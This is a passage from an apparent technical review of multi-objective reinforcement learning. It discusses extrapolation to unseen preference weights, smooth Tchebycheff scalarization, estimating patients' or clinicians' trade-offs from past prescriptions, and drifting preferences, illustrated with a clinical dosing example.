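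### Before and after 1,000 steps of adaptation

In *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a newer method, FP2, on the Shattered and Narrow datasets. They write in an appendix that they kept a random 70% of the episodes, which would leave no region of weights missing. But they report separate scores for held-out regions, which implies that they removed whole regions, as Yuan and colleagues did.

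FP2 is a generative model, related to a diffusion model, that produces short sequences of states and actions. It trains in up to three stages:

1. It learns from all the retained episodes.
2. It continues on the best of them, those on the first two Pareto fronts in the retained data.
3. If episodes from the missing weights become available, it adapts to them for 1,000 steps.

After the second stage, FP2 had a higher hypervolume than MODULI on 11 of the 12 expert datasets with missing weights. The improvement was usually small, with a median of about 1% when the complete and amateur datasets are included.

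The next table gives FP2's hypervolume on the missing weights alone, before and after the third stage. The last column shows the result for the same model trained for 1,000 steps without the first two stages. Each row has its own scale.

| Robot | Gaps, before | Gaps, after | Edges, before | Edges, after | Edges, no earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | 5.70 | 5.83 | 5.40 | 5.65 | 5.17 |
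| Running | 5.69 | 5.73 | 5.47 | 5.54 | 5.15 |
| Hopping | 1.95 | 1.89 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| Walking | 4.87 | 5.05 | 2.46 | 3.93 | 3.65 |
| Swimming | 3.03 | 3.09 | 2.41 | 2.91 | 2.46 |
| Hopping, three rewards | 3.63 | 3.66 | 2.42 | 2.55 | 1.92 |

Adaptation changed the score by −3% to +4% in the gaps and by +1% to +60% at the edges. It helped more at the edges on every task, which suggests that FP2 already interpolated well but had more room to improve at the extremes.

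Extrapolation went badly for the walking robot. At the edges, the fully pre-trained model scored 2.46, while the model with only 1,000 steps of training on the missing region scored 3.65. The earlier training was still useful, because the pre-trained model reached 3.93 after adapting. Even before adaptation, the pre-trained model's preference alignment score was 0.94 out of 1. That score barely reflected the failure because it compares only the direction of the returns with a reference, not their size.

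The adaptation data were the best recorded episodes for the missing weights. A clinic could do the same only if it had records of palliative patients who were treated well, and then it would no longer be extrapolating.

Yang and colleagues also trained FP2 on five of the tasks and adapted it to the sixth for 1,000 steps. On all six tasks, it did better than both MODULI and a model without pre-training. On the walking robot it scored 5.05, against 3.70 for MODULI and 1.84 for the model without pre-training. This is a broader test than a change of weights, because a new robot changes the dynamics as well as the trade-offs. It is less broad for the two hopping tasks, which have different rewards but use the same robot, so the model had already seen that robot move. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated what FP2 learned about trade-offs from what it learned about movement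 in general. Pre-training a second copy on recordings that all reflect the same trade-off would help to separate the two.

### Missing requests and missing behaviour

A policy can fail at new weights because it was never trained on them, or because the data contains no behaviour that suits them. These two causes need different remedies.

Suppose every patient in the clinic's records had a weight between 0.7 and 1, but some received the gentle course because they could not tolerate more. The records then show that C returns (2, 9). Because this return vector does not depend on the weights, a learner can calculate that C is worth 7.6 at w = 0.2. The clinic can do this without new patients if its method also trains on recorded treatments with weights other than the original ones. Envelope Q-learning does this, but a policy that imitates the treatment recorded for each w does not. If no patient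 ever received the gentle course, changing the weights attached to the records would not help, and the clinic would need new data or a reliable model of what gentle doses do.

The relabelling experiments in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* are the best evidence that leaving requested weights out of training can do harm by itself. The researchers changed only the weights attached to stored steps, and the agents could still explore. This change often lowered returns, and mixing the requested weights back in recovered most of the loss. The experiments don't fully isolate the effect, because an agent that learns about fewer weights will also go on to record fewer kinds of behaviour.

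In the offline tests, deleting an episode from D4MORL removes both its weights and its recorded movements, and FP2's third stage restores both. On Zhu and colleagues' narrow spread, the recorded behaviour scored 4.21 million instead of 5.68 million, so missing behaviour probably explains much of the loss there.

Two further versions of the Shattered and Narrow datasets could separate the effect of missing weights from the effect of missing episodes. One would keep all the episodes but replace the held-out weights with the nearest retained ones. The other would leave out the same episodes as the existing datasets but still train on the held-out weights, using whichever remaining episodes score best under them. If missing weights caused most of the drop in performance, developers could fix it by relabelling the data they already have, but if missing episodes did, they would have to collect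 more.

### Assuming too wide or too narrow a range

A fixed policy can do badly if the range of weights it was chosen for is too wide or too narrow. Suppose the clinic prepares for weights spread evenly from 0 to 1 and chooses B, but all its patients have weights between 0.7 and 1. It loses 1.65 on average compared with A, and at most 3. If it prepares for 0.7 to 1 and chooses A, but its patients range from 0 to 1, it loses 1.5 on average compared with B. The average losses are similar, but the largest regret is 9 in the second case.

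When the policy can change with w, training on too wide a range mainly adds training time. Optimistic linear support needs five runs to cover 0 to 1 and two to cover 0.7 to 1, but the larger set of policies does just as well on the narrower range. A conditioned policy trained on weights sampled evenly from 0 to 1 spends only 30% of its training between 0.7 and 1, so it may need longer to do as well there as one trained only on that range. If it trains only from 0.7 to 1 and still chooses A below 0.7, its average return over the full range is 5.0, compared with 7.56 for perfect switching, and more training on the same range would not help.

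The running-robot results fit this asymmetry, since moving from the medium to the wide spread caused no measurable loss of hypervolume, while moving to the narrow one reduced it by 17%. But they do not show whether the wide spread made the policy worse at central weights, because hypervolume covers the whole front. Testing that would require comparing weighted returns at the central weights alone. A wide range can reduce performance at a given weight when the learner has little capacity. Sharma and colleagues' simplified chemotherapy model, for example, did better over the range but lost some return at its training weight.

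Even the complete D4MORL recordings may be too narrow for some users. In FP2's summary of the data for the two-reward hopping task, the weight on running ranges only from 0.32 to 0.56. Zhu and colleagues left out requests for running alone because the robot cannot run without leaving the floor, which also earns the jumping reward. That makes sense if w describes the proportions of the returns, but if w describes how much each reward counts, a weight of 1 on running is a reasonable request for the fastest run, however much jumping it involves. Zhu and colleagues tested their policies at 501 evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1, so about three quarters of the requests for this robot were outside the recorded range.

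A developer can easily detect extrapolation because the user supplies w and the training range is known. The simplest response to a request outside the range is to use the nearest training weights. If the policy is close to optimal at those weights, the bound for stored policies limits the regret. MODULI's planner tends to behave this way without the slider, and Yuan and colleagues found that adding the slider improved hypervolume and return deviation on most of nine Narrow datasets. The published FP2 results do not include this nearest-weights baseline, which would show whether the pre-trained model's low score on the walking robot came from missing behaviour or from poor extrapolation that the developer could have avoided.

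## Trade-offs that are not known, fixed or linear

A clinic can detect extrapolation only if the patient supplies the weights w. It must also assume that a weighted sum describes what the patient wants and that the weights stay the same until treatment ends. Any of these conditions can fail, and choosing better training weights does not always help.

### Compromises that no weights select

Suppose one treatment gives every patient returns of exactly (10, 0) on the two rewards, another gives (0, 10) and a third gives (4, 4). Like policy D in the dosing example, the third treatment is on the Pareto front, but no weights make it the best choice. Its weighted return is 4 at every w, while the better of the other two always has a weighted return of at least 5. Yet it is the only treatment that suits a patient for whom a zero on either reward is unacceptable.

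One reply is that the clinic doesn't need the treatment that returns (4, 4), because tossing a coin between the other two gives an expected return vector of (5, 5), which is better on both rewards. More generally, if a clinic can choose policies at random, the expected return vectors it can achieve form a convex set, and every vector on the Pareto front of that set is optimal for some weights.

The reply works only if the user cares about averages. Let u be the function that scores a return vector, and let G be the return vector from a single run. A developer can maximize the score of the average, u(E[G]), or the average of the scores, E[u(G)]. The two are equal when u is a weighted sum. Suppose instead that u scores a vector by the smaller of its two returns. The average of the coin toss is (5, 5), which scores 5. But every patient gets zero on one reward, so the average of the scores is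 0. The (4, 4) treatment scores 4 under both criteria.

Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car that maximizes speed for half the year and comfort for the other half. Both averages are high, but an owner who wants a minimum of each never has a satisfactory day. Scoring the average suits a delivery company that can offset one trip against another, but not a patient who goes through treatment once. Giving each patient half a course of each treatment would solve this only if the effects added up to (5, 5), and half a course of a drug may achieve very little.

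Maximizing the average of the scores is also harder. If the score is the smaller of the two returns, a patient who has gained 6 points of efficacy and 2 of freedom from side effects should get a gentler dose next, while a patient with the opposite history should get a stronger one. Ordinary value iteration doesn't use past rewards, so the policy needs the totals so far as an extra input.

### Smooth Tchebycheff scalarization

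Tchebycheff scalarization replaces the weighted sum with the largest weighted shortfall, which it minimizes. A shortfall is how far a return falls below an ideal value. With an ideal of 10 and weights of 0.5 for both returns, the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for (10, 0) and (0, 10) but 3 for (4, 4), so (4, 4) ranks highest.

The plain version cannot distinguish (4, 4) from (4, 6), because both have a largest weighted shortfall of 3. The smooth version counts every shortfall:

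u(J, w) = −τ log Σᵢ exp( wᵢ (Iᵢ − Jᵢ) / τ )

Here Iᵢ is the ideal value for reward i. When τ is small, the score depends mostly on the largest shortfall, but improving any reward still raises the score.

Kubo and colleagues proved in May 2026 that this rule gives stable answers in problems with finitely many states and actions, when randomized policies are allowed. For any positive weights, exactly one expected return vector is best, and it lies on the Pareto front. Every vector on the front is best for some weights. If every weight is at least some fixed positive minimum, the best vector moves by at most a constant times the change in the weights.

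Under a weighted sum, by contrast, the best expected return vector with the coin toss available jumps from (0, 10) to (10, 0) as w passes 0.5, and all the mixtures tie at w = 0.5. The smooth rule with τ = 1 selects (5, 5) at w = 0.5, (6.4, 3.6) at 0.6 and (7.8, 2.2) at 0.7. The same w therefore means different things under the two rules, so a developer cannot use the smooth rule with weights that a patient stated for a weighted sum.

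The theorem applies to the score of the average, so the rule still ranks the coin toss above (4, 4). It gives users finer control over averages but does not help a patient who is treated only once.

Kubo and colleagues' algorithm solves a series of ordinary weighted problems. In each round it shifts weight towards the rewards with the largest weighted shortfalls, then improves the policy for those weights while penalizing changes from the previous policy. This penalty keeps the policy from swinging between extremes. After k rounds, the remaining error is at most proportional to 1/k.

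Kubo and colleagues ran the algorithm at 100 settings of the weights in a small problem with four states. Its solutions spread along the whole front, while the weighted sum found only the corners. They then trained neural-network versions, which the continuity proof does not cover, on eight benchmark tasks with discrete actions. The full version had an average rank of 1.75 among six methods on hypervolume, compared with 3.75 for the best method from other researchers. On expected utility, its lead was within the margin of error (3.12 against 3.38). A smaller lead there is unsurprising, because researchers usually calculate expected utility from weighted sums, which do not reward reaching points between the corners. On continuous-control tasks, they tested only a simplified version, because the full update is hard to keep stable there. The simplified version tied for first on hypervolume among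 methods without a learned model of the environment.

### Estimating weights from past decisions

Patients who do have linear trade-offs may be unable to state them. Luckett, Laber and Kosorok (2017), in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, estimate the weights from what clinicians have already prescribed. They assume that clinicians try to do what is best for each patient but do not always succeed. The basic version covers one choice between two treatments and two outcomes:

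1. Fit a regression for each outcome, to predict it from the patient's characteristics and the treatment.
2. For each w on a grid, work out which treatment would be best for every patient.
3. Compare these recommendations with the actual prescriptions, and estimate the probability that a clinician picks the best treatment.
4. Keep the w that makes the actual prescriptions most likely.

This works only if the patients differ. In the earlier example with two courses of treatment, fit patients should switch to the strong course at w = 3/8 and frail patients at w = 2/3. If a clinician gives the strong course to fit patients and the gentle one to frail patients, w lies between those values. From records of fit patients alone, we could infer only that w is above 3/8. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls this ambiguity the central problem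 of the field, since many objectives can explain the same behaviour.

The method also requires records of every patient characteristic that influenced both the prescription and the outcome. If doctors gave the strong course to patients who looked resilient and nobody recorded this, the regression estimates of the drug's benefit would include the effect of the patients' resilience.

In simulations with a true weight of 0.25, the estimates' accuracy depended heavily on how often the clinicians were right. With 100 patients, their standard deviation was 0.22 when clinicians were right 60% of the time and 0.06 when clinicians were right 80% of the time. With 500 patients and clinicians who were right 60% of the time, it was 0.08.

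The loss bound gives the maximum regret that such errors can cause. If every return lies between 0 and 10 and the policy is optimal at the estimated weights, an error of 0.22 in w causes a regret of at most 4.4, and an error of 0.08 at most 1.6. The actual regret is often much lower, and it is zero when the same policy is best at both the estimated and the true weights. In the simulation with 100 patients, a true weight of 0.25 and clinicians who were right 60% of the time, the estimated rule scored 1.75 on average, compared with 1.90 for the best possible rule and 0.39 for the clinicians.

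The results on real data were less reassuring. Luckett and colleagues studied antidepressant prescriptions in STEP-BD, a large study of bipolar disorder. Antidepressants may relieve depression but can also trigger manic episodes. The simplest version of the method gave depression a weight of 0.115 and mania a weight of 0.885. It also estimated that clinicians had chosen the best treatment for only 40% of patients, less than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

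That figure casts doubt on the weights. When the probability of a correct choice is the same for every patient, the likelihood in step 4 depends only on the share of prescriptions that match the recommendations. The likelihood is highest when that share is furthest from one half in either direction, so 40% agreement supports a weight as strongly as 60% does. The method appears to have picked weights whose recommendations clinicians contradicted more often than they followed. The new rules improved the weighted outcome by 0.1–7.1%, but Luckett and colleagues calculated this improvement with the same estimated weights.

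Wang and Wang (2024), in *Adaptive Weight Learning for Multiple Outcome Optimization with Continuous Treatment*, rule out this reversed reading. In their model, the probability of each dose is proportional to exp(β × weighted return), and β must be positive, so clinicians are always more likely to choose a better dose than a worse one. If β were zero, prescriptions would be random and carry no information about w. A patient's prescription also carries no information about w if the dose affects only one outcome, or if both outcomes respond to the dose in exactly the same way.

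Positive β is still an assumption about the clinicians. According to *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026), treatment is often suboptimal because expertise, hospital protocols and patients differ. Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, shows that methods that try to reproduce poor decisions end up with compromise weights. The alternative is to look for weights whose best policy beats the observed decision on every reward. If a clinician chose a treatment that returns (6, 5), any w between 3/8 and 2/3 would do, because the best policy for those weights is B, which returns (7, 6). Choosing weights this way can improve care, but it doesn't show what the patient wants.

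A single estimate also doesn't show how uncertain it is. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) instead learns a distribution of preferences that varies with the context, so that a planner can guard against preferences that are unlikely but have serious consequences if misjudged.

### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A clinic can also learn trade-offs by asking clinicians to compare outcomes. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026) show a clinician two sets of outcomes for a patient of a given age, sex and disease duration, without naming the treatments, and ask which is better. They use the answers to fit a statistical model that gives every set of outcomes a utility, which need not be a weighted sum of those outcomes. In the model, the clinician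 is more likely to choose the better set when the difference in utility is larger.

Each question takes up a clinician's time, so the method limits its questions to those that could affect treatment. For each type of patient, it estimates the probability that a clinician would prefer the outcome under one drug to the outcome under the other, and recommends the first drug if that probability exceeds one half. It then picks the comparison that should be most informative about these probabilities.

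Giordani and colleagues tested this on partly simulated data for 2,000 people with Parkinson's disease. The choice was between levodopa and dopamine agonists, with 13 outcomes. The table shows the mean squared error in the estimated probabilities after 80 comparisons, multiplied by 1,000. BALD picks the comparisons that reveal the most about the whole utility model, and EPIG picks those that best predict how a clinician would judge individual pairs of outcomes.

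| Difference between the drugs | Random questions | BALD | EPIG | Targeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Mild | 10.6 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Strong | 24.3 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 1.3 |

When the difference was mild, the targeted questions also cut regret to about a third of EPIG's. Regret weights each wrong recommendation by how clear the right choice was. By 150 comparisons, EPIG's regret was almost as low, so targeting mainly helps when clinicians have little time.

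The clinician in these tests was a formula with known weights. Real clinicians disagree, and the model represents only an average clinician. The model also treats the drugs' predicted effects as certain. The recommendation depends on how often people would prefer one drug, not on how strongly they would prefer it. If a drug clearly helps six patients in ten and does severe, lasting harm to the other four, the probability of preferring it is about 0.6, and the method recommends it.

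### Hidden weights that drift

Even accurate weights can go out of date. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) handles changes in people's preferences over time by giving recent comparisons more influence when training language models. This helps when preferences shift between rounds of training, but a user's priorities can also change while the policy is acting.

In *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) study an agent that must infer the changing weights itself. Their method, Dynamic Preference Inference (DPI), uses the last few states to produce a probability distribution over the weights. It samples eight sets of weights from this distribution and gives the one with the highest predicted weighted return to a policy conditioned on the weights.

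DPI was tested in two simulated tasks with five rewards each. In the first, the agent waits in a queue and can jump ahead, which is less fair and uses energy. New arrivals can suddenly join, service can slow down, or the agent can lose energy. In the second, the agent crosses a maze where the deadline can shorten by 30%, new hazards can appear and the energy used per step can double. The table gives the average return and the share of episodes in which the agent achieved its goal.

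| Agent | Queue | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | −4.2, 10% | 16.2, 1% |
| Envelope Q-learning with set weights for each event | −3.5, 25% | 10.4, 0% |
| DPI | 10.3, 40% | 30.2, 59% |
| Trained only for the return | 15.0, 1% | 85.6, 0% |
| Trained only for success | −5.6, 47% | −15.3, 61% |
| Told about events, with hand-written rules for the weights | 14.4, 49% | 40.3, 63% |

DPI beat the fixed and event-based weights on both measures, and its success rate in the maze was close to that of the agent with hand-written rules. On a simulated running robot, DPI succeeded in 81% of episodes, compared with 53% for a version of the envelope method and nearly 100% for the hand-written rules.

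However, an agent trained with a fixed reward for success succeeded more often than DPI in both tasks. A policy trained on a fixed objective can therefore handle sudden events if the objective measures the right thing, since the policy's inputs already include the time and energy left. DPI's advantage is that it did reasonably well on both measures.

The experiments also do not show that DPI can discover what a user wants. The agent observes its own situation but no choices or answers from a user, and the tests include no user whose true weights could be compared with the inferred ones. Choosing the weights with the highest predicted return favours goals that are easy to achieve. In the dosing example, V\* is highest at w = 1, so if the candidates covered the whole range, the agent would choose w = 1 and prescribe A, even to a palliative patient whose weight is 0.2. Training penalizes inferred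 weights that are far from equal, which limits the problem but adds no information about the patient.

### Changing preferences that are not linear

Deschamps and colleagues let the user tell the agent about each change, but allow any scoring function that never falls when a return rises. For example, a commuter might normally insist on comfort before speed but drop that condition in an emergency. One network has to handle all these functions without keeping a separate policy for each.

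Their method divides the space of possible returns into a grid and averages the user's score within each cell. It then multiplies the network's parameters by these averages, so similar preferences use similar parts of the network. With ten divisions per reward, the grid grows from 100 cells for two rewards to a million for six.

The agent trained on a sequence of randomly generated scoring functions and was then tested on a larger set, with its scores averaged on a scale from 0 to 1. In the four-room task, its final average was 0.768, compared with 0.638 for the best alternative and 0.514 for the same learning algorithm without the grid. The gains were smaller in Deep Sea Treasure (0.460 against 0.420) and Minecart (0.871 against 0.839).

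On the fruit tree task, which has six rewards, the method scored 0.270 and the unmodified algorithm 0.269. Every agent settled on one fruit early and kept choosing it regardless of the user's preferences. None of the alternatives tested was a network that receives the grid as an ordinary input, so the gains on other tasks may come from giving the network any description of the preferences rather than from the method's way of doing so.

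### A reward left out of training

All these methods assume that training included every reward the user cares about. Suppose a clinic trained on efficacy and freedom from side effects, and patients then ask about time at home. Policies A, B and C return 1, 2 and 3 on time at home. A fourth policy, E, uses tablets instead of infusions and returns 6.5 on efficacy, 5.5 on freedom from side effects and 9 on time at home.

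B scores 0.5 higher than E on each of the two original rewards, so no weighting of those rewards can select E, and neither can the smooth Tchebycheff rule. But E is better than B when the third reward, time at home, has more than about 7% of the weight. With equal weights on all three rewards, E returns 7 and B, the best of the other three policies, returns 5.

Leaving out a reward amounts to training with its weight at zero, so the loss bound still applies. At equal weights, the bound on B's regret is 4.7. But a clinic that never measured time at home can't calculate this bound, because it depends on how much policies can differ on that reward. The loss is smaller when the missing reward tends to rise and fall with the others, as quality of life did with symptoms in much of the CATIE analysis.

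An omitted reward can also distort weights that a clinic estimates from past decisions. Suppose a patient has w = 0.8, so A is best on the two recorded rewards, but the doctor prescribes B because A could damage the patient's heart. An analysis that omits heart damage would place w between 3/8 and 2/3. If a new strong drug without that risk became available, the clinic would undervalue it for this patient. In STEP-BD, replacing mania with side effects as the second outcome moved the estimated weight on depression from 0.115 to 0.798. The second analysis also used more patient characteristics, so the change can't be attributed to the choice of outcome alone. More flexible versions of the second analysis gave a weight of 0.034 and an average weight of 0.239.

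Once someone names the missing reward, the clinic can train a new policy or add an expert for it. With a model of the dynamics, the clinic may not need new patient data, because it can plan for any reward that depends on the states and actions in the model. The planner can find E if those states include whether the patient is in hospital; otherwise the clinic has to collect that information first.
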